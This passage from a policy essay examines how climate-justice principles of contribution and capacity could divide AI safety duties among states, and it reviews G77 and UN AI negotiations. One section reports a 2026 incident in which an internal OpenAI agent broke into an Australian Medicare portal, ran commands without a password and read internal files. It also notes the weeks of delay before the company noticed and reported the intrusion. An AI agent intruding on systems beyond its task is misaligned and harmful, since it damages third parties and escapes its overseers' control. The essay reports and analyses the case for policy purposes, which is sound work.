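Neumayer's climate accounting holds a country responsible for every tonne emitted on its territory, including from private cars, whether or not its government was careless. An AI treaty could divide future duties in the same way, because giving a state a heavier duty does not imply that it was at fault. The host state is also a practical choice because its government can inspect a laboratory or withdraw its licence, and it collects tax on the profits. The state could recover the cost relatively easily, since only a few companies train frontier models, whereas millions of households emit carbon dioxide. A levy on those companies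 would spare citizens who had no part in creating the risk.

### The Australian health portal

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, and this one was an internal version without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent first failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body, then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password. It read internal files and settings and created a small test file on the server. According to OpenAI, the agent opened no patient records.

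| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent enters the portal |
| 11–12 August | OpenAI finds the intrusion while reviewing past training and evaluation runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Staff see the email during a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its server |
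| 24 September | The Australian public learns of the breach |
| 10 November | The government accepts the recommendations of a rapid review |

OpenAI thus took almost eight weeks to notice the intrusion and about another month to report it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a digest of press coverage, reports that the company says it wanted to finish its investigation first but accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI's agents entered at least four Australian government sites, including the portal, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026).

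The case fits Shue's principle well. OpenAI was training a model for its own benefit, Australian agencies had to investigate and repair the damage, and no one in Australia had agreed to take part. OpenAI did not intend the break-in and did not know about it until August, but its ignorance is at best a partial excuse because the general danger was familiar. Within a week of the intrusion, and long before the Australian government knew of it, Australia's spy agency had co-signed a warning about AI-powered cyberattacks (Insurance Business, *Australia's spy agency co-signs an urgent AI cyber warning*, 2026).

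If contributing to the risk brings heavier duties, the United States would owe more than Australia because it hosts OpenAI and can regulate it. Its first duty would be to make developers contain and monitor their agents during training. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in unexpected ways. The United States would have to require the same monitoring of every frontier developer, including those that have not yet had an accident.

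It would also have to set a deadline for telling the affected state. The incident practices that American agencies published in October are voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notification is at their own discretion and said they would welcome a law, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. A short deadline is feasible, since Kwon said that OpenAI had told the state of New South Wales about a later intrusion within 48 hours. If the same limit had applied in August, Canberra would have known almost four weeks earlier. Monitoring matters more, because a deadline would not have shortened the eight weeks that passed before OpenAI noticed.

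Lastly, the United States would have to ensure that Australia recovered its reasonable costs, preferably from OpenAI. The company apologised and promised an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026), but it did so voluntarily. By Shue's reasoning, the payment should cover the damage without adding a penalty.

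Australia was partly to blame for how the incident unfolded. Its government afterwards ordered departments to check their outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026), and the news took nine days to get from the inbox to the prime minister's office. The United States should not have to pay to replace old Australian software. But having weak security does not amount to consenting to be hacked. Australia's failings would reduce the compensation it is owed, but would not shift the duty to control the agent onto Australia.

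Australia is also preparing to act by itself. It plans a law in 2027 with mandatory incident reports and a regulator that can examine models and fine companies, but the details are not settled. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the review's third recommendation, which is only to "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines. Australia can put pressure on companies that want to sell there, but it cannot easily inspect a training run in California. A small Pacific state would have even less leverage, so it would have more to gain from duties on the host state.

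Any such system would need to avoid penalising the reporting of incidents. OpenAI found the intrusion because it searched through billions of past runs. If every reported incident made a developer's home state look more dangerous and raised its duties, companies and governments would have a reason not to search for incidents. Australia is expected to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, from the news aggregator HeadTopics. A treaty could similarly protect states that report incidents by basing the heavier duties on the training they host rather than the number of incidents they report.

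## The view that the most capable states should carry the heavier duties

After the Medicare break-in, Australia knew which company had run the agent and which government could regulate that company. Other victims may know neither. Suppose attackers download an open model, remove its safeguards and use it to shut down a hospital in Peru. Investigators may never identify them, and the developer's home state may have required every sensible test. Supporters of the capacity ground could still say that the states with enough money and expertise should help get the hospital running again and make the next attack harder.

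### Why ability may matter more than blame

This view appeals to negotiators because states don't have to agree on who caused the problem before they accept duties. The United States and China could each take on duties that match their present means without agreeing on who started the AI race. The United States accepted a leading role at Rio on the basis of its present means. Assigning duties by ability also places them on governments that can perform them. A ministry with two computer scientists cannot test a frontier model, even if a treaty requires it.

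The political philosopher Simon Caney (2010) gives the moral argument in *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*. His Ability to Pay Principle holds that the wealthy should bear the burden of a problem, and that their share should grow with their wealth. The wealthy will object that they did not cause the problem. Caney replies that when nobody now living caused it, either the wealthy pay, the poor pay, or everyone does nothing and leaves the victims to bear the harm. Each option burdens people who are not at fault, so not being at fault cannot exempt the wealthy. They have the least reason to complain, because they can pay without giving up anything they reasonably need.

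Caney adds that people already accept duties of this kind. If someone in the next seat suddenly falls ill, a person who can help should do so, and it would be odd to refuse because they didn't cause the illness. In his view, the duty applies only when helping is not too demanding.

Ability is also easier to apply than contribution, though only for some duties. To pay for a sea wall, governments need to know what it costs and who can afford it, but not whose emissions raised the sea. Caney points out that this advantage disappears when the aim is to prevent warming, since any rule to prevent it has to identify the activities that cause it. Similarly, for AI, a fund for repairing hospital computers after attacks could collect money from rich states without tracing the attacks, while a rule to prevent attacks would have to target the training or release of dangerous models.

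### Caney's combined account

Caney would use ability to supplement contribution, not replace it. His first principle makes people bear the climate burdens they have caused, unless this would push them below a decent standard of living. It assigns some harm to nobody, which he calls the Remainder: the effects of emissions by people now dead, of natural changes in the climate, and of emissions that poor people need in order to live decently. His second principle assigns the Remainder to the wealthy and gives a larger share to those whose wealth came about unjustly.

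Caney defends the larger share by comparing two equally rich people, one whose fortune came from an injustice and one whose fortune did not. Both can argue that taxing them would slow economic growth or restrict their liberty, but only the second can add that she came by her money fairly, so she has a better case for keeping it. Caney first applies this reasoning to fortunes made in ways that damaged the climate, then extends it to all unjust wealth, including wealth from the slave trade. He does not offer a formula for dividing the cost between the two groups.

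AI would have its own Remainder, because some attackers would stay anonymous, some developers would go bankrupt, and some accidents would happen despite proper care. Dead polluters and natural causes would matter little. Under Caney's first principle, OpenAI or its home state would pay for the Medicare incident. Under his second, rich states would help the hospital in Peru. His extra charge on unjust wealth is less useful in a treaty, because negotiators who had avoided a dispute about the AI race would have to take up a much older one about colonial fortunes.

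A rule based on ability may also encourage delay. Future generations will probably be richer, so a government could propose that they pay. Caney replies that the damage will cost more by then, and that it is wrong to let people come to harm with the intention of compensating them later. A developer might similarly propose delaying expensive safeguards until better AI systems can do the work cheaply. Caney's reply applies here too, especially to published weights.

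### An index that combines the two grounds

The most complete attempt to turn contribution and capacity into numbers is a climate proposal called Greenhouse Development Rights. Baer, Athanasiou and colleagues, in *The Greenhouse Development Rights Framework*, whose second edition appeared in 2008, gave every country a percentage of the world's climate bill. They used this formula for what they called the Responsibility and Capacity Indicator (RCI):

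RCI = aR + bC

R is the country's share of global responsibility, and C is its share of global capacity. The weights a and b add up to 1, and each is 0.5 in the standard version.

To calculate capacity, Baer and colleagues add up the part of each person's income above $7,500 a year, adjusted for differences in prices between countries. They set this threshold 25% above $6,000, the level at which malnutrition, high infant mortality and poor schooling begin to disappear. They measure responsibility as carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels since 1990, when the UN's panel of climate scientists first reported, minus emissions from consumption below the threshold. They accept that an earlier start date is defensible and would shift more of the cost to the old industrial countries.

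Baer and colleagues apply the threshold to individual incomes, not national averages, so that a country's rich citizens cannot "hide behind the poor". To illustrate this, they compare two imaginary countries, each with a million inhabitants and an average income of $5,000. In the first, everyone earns $5,000, which is below the threshold, so the country has no capacity. In the second, 99 per cent of people earn $1,000 and the remaining 10,000 earn $401,000 each. Their income above the threshold comes to about $3.9 billion, and the country has to contribute accordingly.

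The table gives four countries' projected shares of the world total, in per cent.

| Country | Responsibility only, 2010 (a = 1, b = 0) | Capacity only, 2010 (a = 0, b = 1) | Equal weights, 2010 | Equal weights, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 36.4 | 29.7 | 33.1 | 25.5 |
| China | 5.2 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 15.2 |
| Russia | 4.9 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| India | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

Russia's share would be almost twice as large if it were based on emissions rather than wealth. China's share is about the same on either ground, but it nearly triples in two decades because the index recalculates every country's share as incomes and emissions change. This happens without any renegotiation of who counts as a developed country. The index's successor, the Climate Equity Reference Project, recalculates shares for each year and lets users choose the weights.

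Other technical choices can matter more than the weights. *Climate Finance* (Beynon and Wickstead, 2024), from the Center for Global Development, an American think tank, multiplied each country's emissions per person since 1979 by its total national income, which gave China a share of about 7 per cent. Averaging each country's share of emissions and its share of income instead, with no exemption for the poor, raised China's share to 19 per cent. Both methods use contribution and capacity, and neither is obviously unfair. Agreeing to "combine the two grounds" in an AI treaty would therefore commit a government to very little until it saw the formula.

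An AI treaty could use the capacity half of the index almost unchanged to divide the cost of inspections or of help for poorer states. The responsibility half would need a measure of contribution to AI risk instead of tonnes of carbon dioxide. But the method works only for duties that one country can perform in another's place. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so the United States can meet part of its share by paying for cuts in India. Paying to secure a laboratory in Bangalore would not make up for leaving one in California unguarded.

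### Two meanings of capacity

The climate convention's phrase "respective capabilities" covers both money and technical skill. Treating them together does little harm in climate policy, because the skill to build good wind turbines does not itself warm the planet. In AI, a state's capacity to bear costs depends on its wealth and on institutions such as courts and regulators. Its capacity to develop advanced AI depends on chips, electricity, researchers and investors, and a state with these can also cause the danger.

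*The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, distinguishes five kinds of AI capacity: technological infrastructure, research, capital and industry, skilled people, and institutions that can regulate. It uses them to explain why governments approach AI rules differently. If a treaty added the five into a single score, a state with huge data centres and no regulator could score the same as one with an excellent regulator and few chips, even though the first would need inspectors and the second could supply them.

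The two capacities also justify different duties. A state that can bear costs should pay into common funds, test models for governments that cannot, and help after an attack. A state whose territory has the means to train a frontier model should license that training, protect the weights and admit inspectors, even if it is poor. It should do so before the first large training run, when it has not yet contributed to any risk. Assigning duties by capacity thus fills a gap in the contribution ground, which offers little basis for placing duties on a newcomer until something has happened in its territory.

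A researcher who can find dangerous capabilities in a model can often help to build one that has them. When a rich state trains foreign specialists to test models, it may therefore also improve the recipient state's ability to build them. That is a reason to let the recipient's safety duties grow along with the help, though a poor reason to refuse it.

### Where contribution and capacity lead to different duties

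It makes little difference for the United States and China whether duties are based on hosting the risk or on being able to control it, because both governments host the risk and have the experts and agencies to control it. The two countries still produce most of the leading models, as Cai and Guan note. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025 and Chinese private investment was $12.4 billion, although the Chinese figure leaves out state money and so probably understates China's effort. China may ask to pay less as a developing country, but its income per person has no bearing on how well its laboratories should guard their models.

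Norway is rich and has no frontier developer. It would owe little on the contribution ground beyond policing the misuse of AI at home, but on the capacity ground it should pay a substantial amount towards testing and assistance. Its public investment fund also owns shares in the large American technology companies, which would be a further reason to charge it under Shue's argument about people who benefit from a harm.

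The United Arab Emirates hosts data centres for American technology companies. If one of these companies trained a frontier model there, the United States could license the company, but only the Emirates could admit inspectors to the site. Both states would have contributed to the risk and both would have the means to control it, so neither contribution nor capacity would settle which of them should be responsible. A sensible treaty would make the host responsible for guarding the building and admitting inspectors, and the company's home state responsible for licensing and testing. If the treaty did not assign duties to both, each government could leave the work to the other. A poorer host should have the same duties, but the company could pay for the guards.

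Drafters also should not use the number of data centres to measure capacity. Cai and Guan cite an industry map that shows more than 4,400 in the United States, about 500 each in Germany and the United Kingdom, and around 369 in China. By that count, the United Kingdom would carry heavier duties than China, because the map counts a small server hall the same as an enormous AI complex.

The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government decides which foreign customers may buy them. The Netherlands has no leading AI developer and contributes only remotely to what others do with the chips. But it can slow the spread of dangerous computing power in a way no richer state can, so the capacity ground gives it a strong duty to check its exports. Other states would benefit from those checks too, so they should share the cost if ASML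 loses sales. Taiwan, which makes many of the chips, has similar power, but it is not a UN member, and a treaty negotiated there might leave it out.

India shows most clearly why the two meanings of capacity need separate rules. Baer and colleagues estimated that only about 6 per cent of Indians would have incomes above $7,500 in 2010, and that the country would still owe just 2.3 per cent of the climate bill in 2030. Yet an Indian company might train a frontier model long before most Indians are well off, since this takes only one rich company. India would then owe a small payment to any common fund and the full set of safety duties for that company, which could bear most of the cost. Caney argues that duties fall on firms and individuals as well as states, and Baer and colleagues make a related point about Mukesh Ambani, an Indian billionaire who was building a 60-storey home in Mumbai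 at an estimated cost of half a billion dollars.

### Does the rule punish investment?

Duties that grow with capacity may give a government less reason to build capacity, though this worry is easy to exaggerate when the duty is a payment. Baer and colleagues project world income of $68 trillion for 2010, of which $40 trillion is above their threshold and counts as capacity. If a programme cost 1 per cent of world income and countries shared the whole bill in proportion to capacity, a country would pay 1.7 cents of each additional dollar it earned above the threshold. Few governments would turn down economic growth to avoid that charge, and an AI inspection system should cost far less than a programme to stabilise the climate.

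Stricter licensing and security rules might discourage some investment in frontier training, which is partly their purpose, because a company that cannot afford to protect a model should not train it. A treaty can avoid discouraging other investment by applying these duties only above a high level of compute, so that a hospital's diagnostic system, for example, is not subject to foreign inspection.

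The objection is stronger for regulators. If a state had to do more because it had built a good testing institute, it could lower its duties by closing the institute. A treaty should therefore base duties on what a state could afford rather than on what it has chosen to set up. National income is a crude measure of this, but a government cannot reduce it by defunding a regulator.

### Does it excuse careless poor states?

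Neither Caney nor Baer and colleagues take the capacity ground so far that it would allow a government with little money to host badly guarded models, though such a government might claim that it does. Caney thinks that poor people, too, would act wrongly by developing with high emissions when a cleaner path would cost them little. In Baer and colleagues' index, low capacity reduces what a country pays, but many of the emission cuts would still take place in poor countries, and rich countries would pay for them.

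The case for a subsistence exemption is also much weaker for AI. A family may have to burn coal to keep warm, but nobody needs a poorly guarded frontier model to live decently. If a state cannot protect such a model and no one will pay for the protection, it can wait to host one. It may lose investment and jobs by waiting, which is a fair reason to ask for help but not to host the model without protection.

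### Will rich states accept an open-ended bill?

Climate campaigners have shown how large a duty based on contribution and capacity can become. WEDO (2024), a women's environmental organisation, published a plan that puts the American fair share for 2035 at 203 per cent below 2005 emissions. The United States would have to eliminate all its own emissions and then bring about larger cuts abroad. Under the same plan, it would also give poorer countries $446 billion a year in grants, according to Down To Earth's *How can US make its climate commitments fair*. Beynon and Wickstead, who support fair shares, found that the United States' share of climate finance was over 40 per cent in almost every version of their model, and they saw "no prospect" of its paying that much.

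They respond by letting users cap a country's share. Capping the United States at 20 per cent raises every other country's share by about half, China's, for example, from 7.8 to 11.7 per cent. A cap may therefore keep one large payer in the treaty but cause several others to leave.

AI negotiators can do better by agreeing on the budget before dividing it. The climate bill is open-ended because it depends on how much the whole world emits and how much damage follows. For AI, governments can price a fixed number of inspectors, testing centres and security grants in advance, and review the total every few years. They could not price compensation for a catastrophe in advance, so a treaty that promised it would also create an open-ended bill. Rich states may well insist on leaving compensation out.

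A limit on what a state pays should not limit its other duties. Even if the United States had paid its full share into a common fund, it would still have to make OpenAI control its agents, however much that cost the company.

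## What developing countries ask for in AI negotiations

Contribution and capacity are grounds for deciding which states owe more, but in UN talks on AI, developing countries have mostly argued about what they lack and who should help them get it. The Group of 77 has made this case since 2023 without naming common but differentiated responsibilities, although it still insists on the principle in talks on sustainable development. The most likely reason is that governments have not yet negotiated any global AI duty that the group's members would need relief from.

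### The Group of 77's requests

The G77 settled most of its position early. In May 2023, while UN members were preparing the Global Digital Compact, a political agreement on digital technology, a Cuban diplomat delivered the *Statement of the Group of 77 and China* (2023). He asked for preferential access to advanced technologies, an end to discriminatory restrictions and help with building skills. He pointed out that developing countries also had to pay for schools, health care and recovery from the pandemic. He also suggested that the compact explore regulatory standards for AI, provided that developing countries participated effectively.

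The General Assembly then adopted two resolutions. In resolution 78/311 of July 2024, which China introduced, it called for more cooperation on capacity building, meaning help with the skills, infrastructure, finance and institutions that let a state use or regulate AI. In resolution 79/325 of August 2025, it created a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which meets once a year for up to two days, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*. Neither resolution requires states to test AI models or pay for anyone else's data centres.

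The G77 prepared for the first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with a series of statements. In January, in its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), it asked that finance, capacity building and technology transfer accompany any discussion of AI rules. It also wanted developing countries to build their own AI capabilities. In April it asked for the draft programme to mention the Global Fund on AI, a proposed source of money for capacity building that the draft had left out. In May it gave its longest account of the obstacles its members face. At the Dialogue, Uruguay's delegation spoke for the G77 and called AI "first and foremost, a development issue".

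| Request | What the Group asked for | When |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Preferential access; transfer on fair terms; access to data, computing resources and foundation models | May 2023, May 2026 |
| Money | Adequate and predictable finance; a start to voluntary funding schemes | January, May and July 2026 |
| Skills and institutions | Lasting support for universities, research centres and regulators, beyond isolated training courses | July 2026 |
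| Fewer restrictions | Scrutiny of measures that limit the flow of technology; a discussion of unilateral coercive measures | April and May 2026 |
| A voice | A part in setting standards; travel support; no overlapping sessions, because many delegations are small | April and May 2026 |
| Room for national policy | Rules that respect national circumstances, capacities and development priorities | May and July 2026 |

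Most of these requests are for assistance, which a treaty can provide without changing anyone's safety duties. The exception is the request for room to set national policy. In May the Group said that AI rules should support development pathways "rather than constrain" them. A government could read that as a request for a later deadline, or as permission to skip any safety rule that slows investment. In July the Group endorsed transparency, accountability and human oversight, but said countries would need concrete support to implement them. This resembles Article 4(7) of the climate convention, although the Group did not claim that lack of support would release a country from its duties.

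The requests for technology are harder to reconcile with safety. The Group did not distinguish between a few hundred chips for a university and enough chips to train a frontier model. Dutch export checks on chip-making machines would be among the restrictions the Group wants governments to examine. A treaty could meet much of the demand by leaving small purchases unrestricted, or by giving researchers time on a guarded and inspected data centre abroad, but neither would satisfy a government that wants its own frontier developer.

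The Group has said less about the dangers that worry supporters of a frontier AI treaty. In May it argued that voluntary approaches alone could not deal with systemic risks, but its examples were bias, lack of transparency, surveillance and manipulation. It did not mention stolen weights or escaped agents. The Dialogue took place before OpenAI discovered the Medicare break-in, which may change what governments ask for at the next session, in New York in May 2027.

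Developing countries have pursued similar aims elsewhere. In July 2025, the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, India and China, issued a statement on AI. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as a call for an international framework built around inclusiveness, fairness and sustainable development. India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The South Centre, a research body that developing countries run together, treats the summit in *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) as an example of how global talks can take up their priorities. The summit's New Delhi Declaration does not bind the governments that endorsed it.

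### Who uses the phrase

The G77 did invoke the principle in May 2025, but outside the AI negotiations, in talks on a draft declaration for the UN's annual forum on sustainable development. In its *Statement of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), it asked that the declaration reflect the Rio principles, including common but differentiated responsibilities, to address equity and "historical responsibilities". It dealt with AI separately, asking that any reference to the technology rest on accessibility, affordability and inclusiveness, and that the declaration cover the emerging AI gap and the risks of AI for workers. The phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities" does not appear in the Group's AI statements of May 2023 or of January, April, May and July 2026. Individual members may have gone further in their own speeches in Geneva.

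According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Dialogue's co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, saw emerging agreement in four areas: AI's promise for development, the persistent divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. The four areas do not include a division of safety duties.

Civil society groups were more direct. In a joint statement, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance called on the Dialogue to apply common but differentiated responsibilities to AI cooperation. The statement was published by CIPESA (2026), an African digital policy organisation that belongs to the Alliance. The Forum has 45 member organisations and the Alliance has 26, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026). The coalitions argue that trade, tax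 and intellectual property rules move wealth from South to North. They want global commitments to pay for locally led AI infrastructure and models in the South, and a shared public computing facility modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

This is a version of the contribution ground, but on this account rich countries have contributed to inequality rather than to the risk of a catastrophe. The coalitions want every country to suspend the sale and use of the AI systems that most threaten human rights, including spyware and autonomous weapons, and they do not ask for lighter safety rules in the South. These positions are compatible, since a treaty can ban the same things everywhere and still have a few states pay most of the costs.

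It is less clear which states would have lighter duties. Lean (2026), in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, interprets the coalitions as dividing states into developed and developing countries. Yet the coalitions complain of domination by both American and Chinese corporations, and a simple split between developed and developing countries would give China lighter duties.

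### Why ask for help before there are duties to divide?

In 1992 developing countries were negotiating a convention that might have limited their emissions, so a principle that rich countries should act first was useful to them. They have less use for it in AI negotiations, because no AI treaty under negotiation at the UN would force a laboratory in Nairobi or Dhaka to close. A government that asks for a lighter share of a duty also concedes that the duty should exist, and it has little reason to do that before it has seen a draft.

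The phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities" also has drawbacks. In the pandemic negotiations, rich countries resisted it but accepted some of the assistance that its supporters wanted. A diplomat who remembers those talks might well ask for money without using the phrase.

The contribution ground would also be awkward for the Group because it negotiates together with China, which hosts frontier developers and would therefore owe more. The capacity ground could later become awkward for other members, whose duties would grow if they built their own AI industries. Asking for help avoids both problems. The Group has not given these reasons in its statements, but they fit its choice of words.

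Waiting is also risky because smaller groups of states are already writing the standards that a treaty may later adopt. According to UN figures cited by Zeng and colleagues, 118 of the 193 UN members had taken part in none of seven major international AI initiatives, and only seven had taken part in all of them. If others define what counts as a frontier model or an adequate test, the Group may no longer be able to negotiate the duties themselves, only deadlines and funding.

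### A proposal to divide duties by three criteria

The most explicit plan for dividing AI duties comes from experts and companies, in a report Zeng and colleagues wrote for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. The report's leaders work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge, and its contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud and Tencent. It is better evidence of how people in Chinese research and industry think than of what the Chinese government would sign.

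Zeng and colleagues object that developing countries bear heavy compliance costs under rules they had little say in. They propose sharing responsibility among countries according to level of development, technological capacity and "governance foundation", which presumably means laws and regulators. They cite two precedents, common but differentiated responsibilities in the climate convention and special and differential treatment in the WTO. The leading developers would be responsible for assessing and governing the risks of frontier models, and the affected parties would have a right to supervise them.

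Countries without a frontier developer could benefit more from that right than from a lighter duty. Australia might have used it to demand records from OpenAI instead of relying on what the company chose to disclose. Zeng and colleagues do not explain how the right would work. The United States would be unlikely to let every affected government send its own inspectors to California, but a common inspectorate could act for all of them.

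The three criteria can conflict, as they would for India if it hosted a frontier developer. It is also unclear whether a country with a weak regulator should have fewer duties or more outside supervision. Zeng and colleagues don't say how to weigh the criteria in such cases. Their scheme would work best if each criterion governed something different. A country's level of development could determine what it pays, its technological capacity could determine its safety duties, and the state of its institutions could determine how much help and inspection it receives.

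Zeng and colleagues warn that a regulatory gap in any single country could grow into a global risk, which is a reason to keep the safety duties strict. They call this the "barrel effect", because a barrel holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows. Under their plan, a poor country with a dangerous model could claim money and technical help, but it would be hard to justify letting it guard the model badly.

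Their ideas about finance are more concrete. They suggest AI development funds at the World Bank and regional development banks, and debt relief for countries that meet agreed capacity-building targets. Lenders could include safety among those targets, for example by rewarding a government that sets up an office that can receive and act on incident reports.

### What others have offered so far

The proposed Global Fund on AI would rely on voluntary contributions, unlike the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund, to which developed countries pay assessed shares. The UN Secretary-General set out options in a report on "innovative voluntary financing". In July 2026 the Group was still asking governments to implement them, which suggests that little money had arrived. The Group seems to have accepted voluntary funding, although it considers voluntary approaches inadequate for controlling AI's risks.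 Donors will accept such a fund more readily than a formula like the Responsibility and Capacity Indicator, but recipients cannot plan a testing institute around contributions that may stop after a year.

The UN runs many AI programmes and has begun to list them in an online AI Resource Hub. In the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, an automatic transcript of the Dialogue, a UNESCO official counted 623 initiatives across 66 UN bodies. Only 87 of the initiatives involved more than one body. The work produced 508 AI tools and 498 research products, compared with 152 entries for training and reporting of results. A ministry that needs five people who can evaluate a model may get little from another report, but the hub should at least help it find existing fellowships.

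Some developing countries also help each other. Under Brazil's national AI plan, researchers are working with Latin American and African partners on 100 projects, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). It cites this as an example of a "compute coalition", in which countries pool computing resources and expertise to depend less on the United States and China.

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and launched it in Shanghai a year later. The month it launched, Xi Jinping opened the city's annual AI conference with the president of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand in attendance (Jiemian, *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, 2026). Developing countries may welcome a second source of help, especially if Washington offers little. Whether the organisation improves safety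 will depend on what it provides. Courses for regulators would help a government supervise any model, whereas subsidised Chinese systems would mainly change which foreign supplier the government depends on.

None of these offers requires the recipient to accept a safety duty in return. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposes linking access and safety more closely. It recommends a single roadmap, with annexes that governments could negotiate, covering both a common framework for evaluating frontier models and equitable access to the technology. Under such a bargain, a country might gain computing time by agreeing to report incidents. Rich states would have a safety reason to pay for access, and the Group could offer safety commitments in exchange.

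### Countries with different needs

The Group speaks for governments with very different AI industries. In a Fudan report on these differences, Cai and Guan find that the Global South is not one group in AI governance. At a leaders' meeting summarised in Digital Watch's *Leaders' Plenary*, India reported that it had 38,000 graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs, in service and another 24,000 to come. Zeng and colleagues report that Africa has less than 1 per cent of the world's most powerful supercomputers and that, relative to income per person, graphics processors often cost African buyers 10 to 30 times as much as buyers in developed countries.

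A treaty that treated all developing countries alike would serve the poorest ones badly. India and Brazil could use up most of a computing fund before a smaller country had finished applying. They could also host frontier training much sooner than poorer countries could, so an exemption written for Malawi would be most useful to an Indian company.

The Group can reply that its members share an interest in money, training and a say over the rules even though their industries differ. It has asked for help that follows each country's own priorities. Drafters will have more difficulty deciding who qualifies. Unity gives the Group bargaining power, and its richer members may resist criteria that reserve grants for the poorest. Setting separate criteria for each kind of help would make this easier. For example, India could contribute trainers to a common programme while its poorer states still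 received support for digital health.

### China as developing country and AI leader

The Group's full name, the Group of 77 and China, lists China separately, but the two negotiate as one. Their May statement complained that a few countries and corporations, "mainly from the North", controlled AI's data, computing power and technology. This was an odd complaint to make jointly with China, which is one of the two countries with the most advanced models. Lean cites an analysis by the American think tank RAND in which American language models received about 93 per cent of visits to the main platforms in August 2025, and Chinese ones 6 per cent. Website visits understate China's reach, however, because they leave out people who download open Chinese models and run them on their own computers.

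China's income per person may justify a smaller payment, but not weaker security for its models. If the treaty relied only on a list of developing countries with lighter duties, including China would put one of the two main sources of risk under the weaker rules.

In September 2025 Premier Li Qiang said that China would not seek new special and differential treatment in current or future WTO negotiations. China kept its existing treatment and continued to call itself a developing country. The statement does not apply to AI, but China could follow this precedent by making a similar one about core safety duties while staying aligned with the Group. The other members would have good reason to ask for it, because American negotiators are unlikely to accept a rule that is stricter for OpenAI than for DeepSeek.

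Countries would still disagree over payment. China can present its help as voluntary cooperation among developing countries. In its 2025 statement, the Group described such cooperation on ocean policy as a complement to aid from the North and "not a substitute" for it. Similar wording in an AI treaty would let China give generously without being obliged to give anything.

### A UN process that the United States rejects

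The Group wants the UN to lead, but the United States does not. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. This is a serious obstacle because the United States hosts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it would have to perform many of the duties in any frontier AI treaty.

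Chatham House concludes that the Dialogue cannot impose binding limits on the United States or China, or compete with their groupings, the American-led Pax Silica and the new organisation in Shanghai. It sees more promise in technical agreements among the remaining countries. In Geneva, Costa Rica suggested a goal of minimum compatibility between national rules by 2027, which could include shared terms, comparable risk categories and incident reports that other countries can use. A developer in a small country could then show several governments that it complies without paying for a new certificate each time.

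Such agreements would save money and might speed up warnings, but they would not oblige an American laboratory to contain its agents. To impose that obligation, the Group needs either a change in US policy or rules on market access that would be too costly for American companies to ignore. Its members may still be right to use the UN in the meantime. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that 163 countries sent delegations to Geneva, far more than have joined most other AI initiatives. Funding and training can also begin without American consent.

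### Could aid take the place of duties?

At the end of its July statement, the Group proposed to judge the Dialogue by whether more developing countries gained access to knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships. By that standard, the process could succeed without making any frontier model safer. This might suit the states that host the developers, which could pay for fellowships and data centres, gain goodwill, and postpone any discussion of licensing or inspection. Poor countries would get some help but remain exposed to accidents they cannot prevent or investigate.

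The objection is strongest against gifts of chips and models, which widen access and may create more places where something can go wrong. It is much weaker against help for regulators. Even Australia, a rich country with an experienced civil service, was slow to pass OpenAI's warning on to its prime minister. A government with no trained staff might not recognise such a warning, so paying for an incident team is a safety measure.

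Developing countries have the opposite worry, that they will be given duties without aid. Rich states could write testing and certification rules that only their own companies can afford to meet, and present them as safety measures. Putting the duties and the aid in one treaty would protect both sides. States that already host frontier training would accept licensing and inspection from the first day, since they can already pay for them, and funding for other countries' regulators would start at the same time. A country that wanted to host frontier training would first have to meet the full security standard, with help if it needed it.

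## The view that every state should owe the same core safety duties

Supporters of uniform duties can agree to most of the Group of 77's requests for help. They accept that states may pay different amounts and receive different help, but they want every country to forbid the same dangerous training, require the same tests and set the same security standard for model weights, all from the same date. They argue that a lighter duty for one state may undo what the others achieve with stricter ones.

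### Why one exemption may undo the rest

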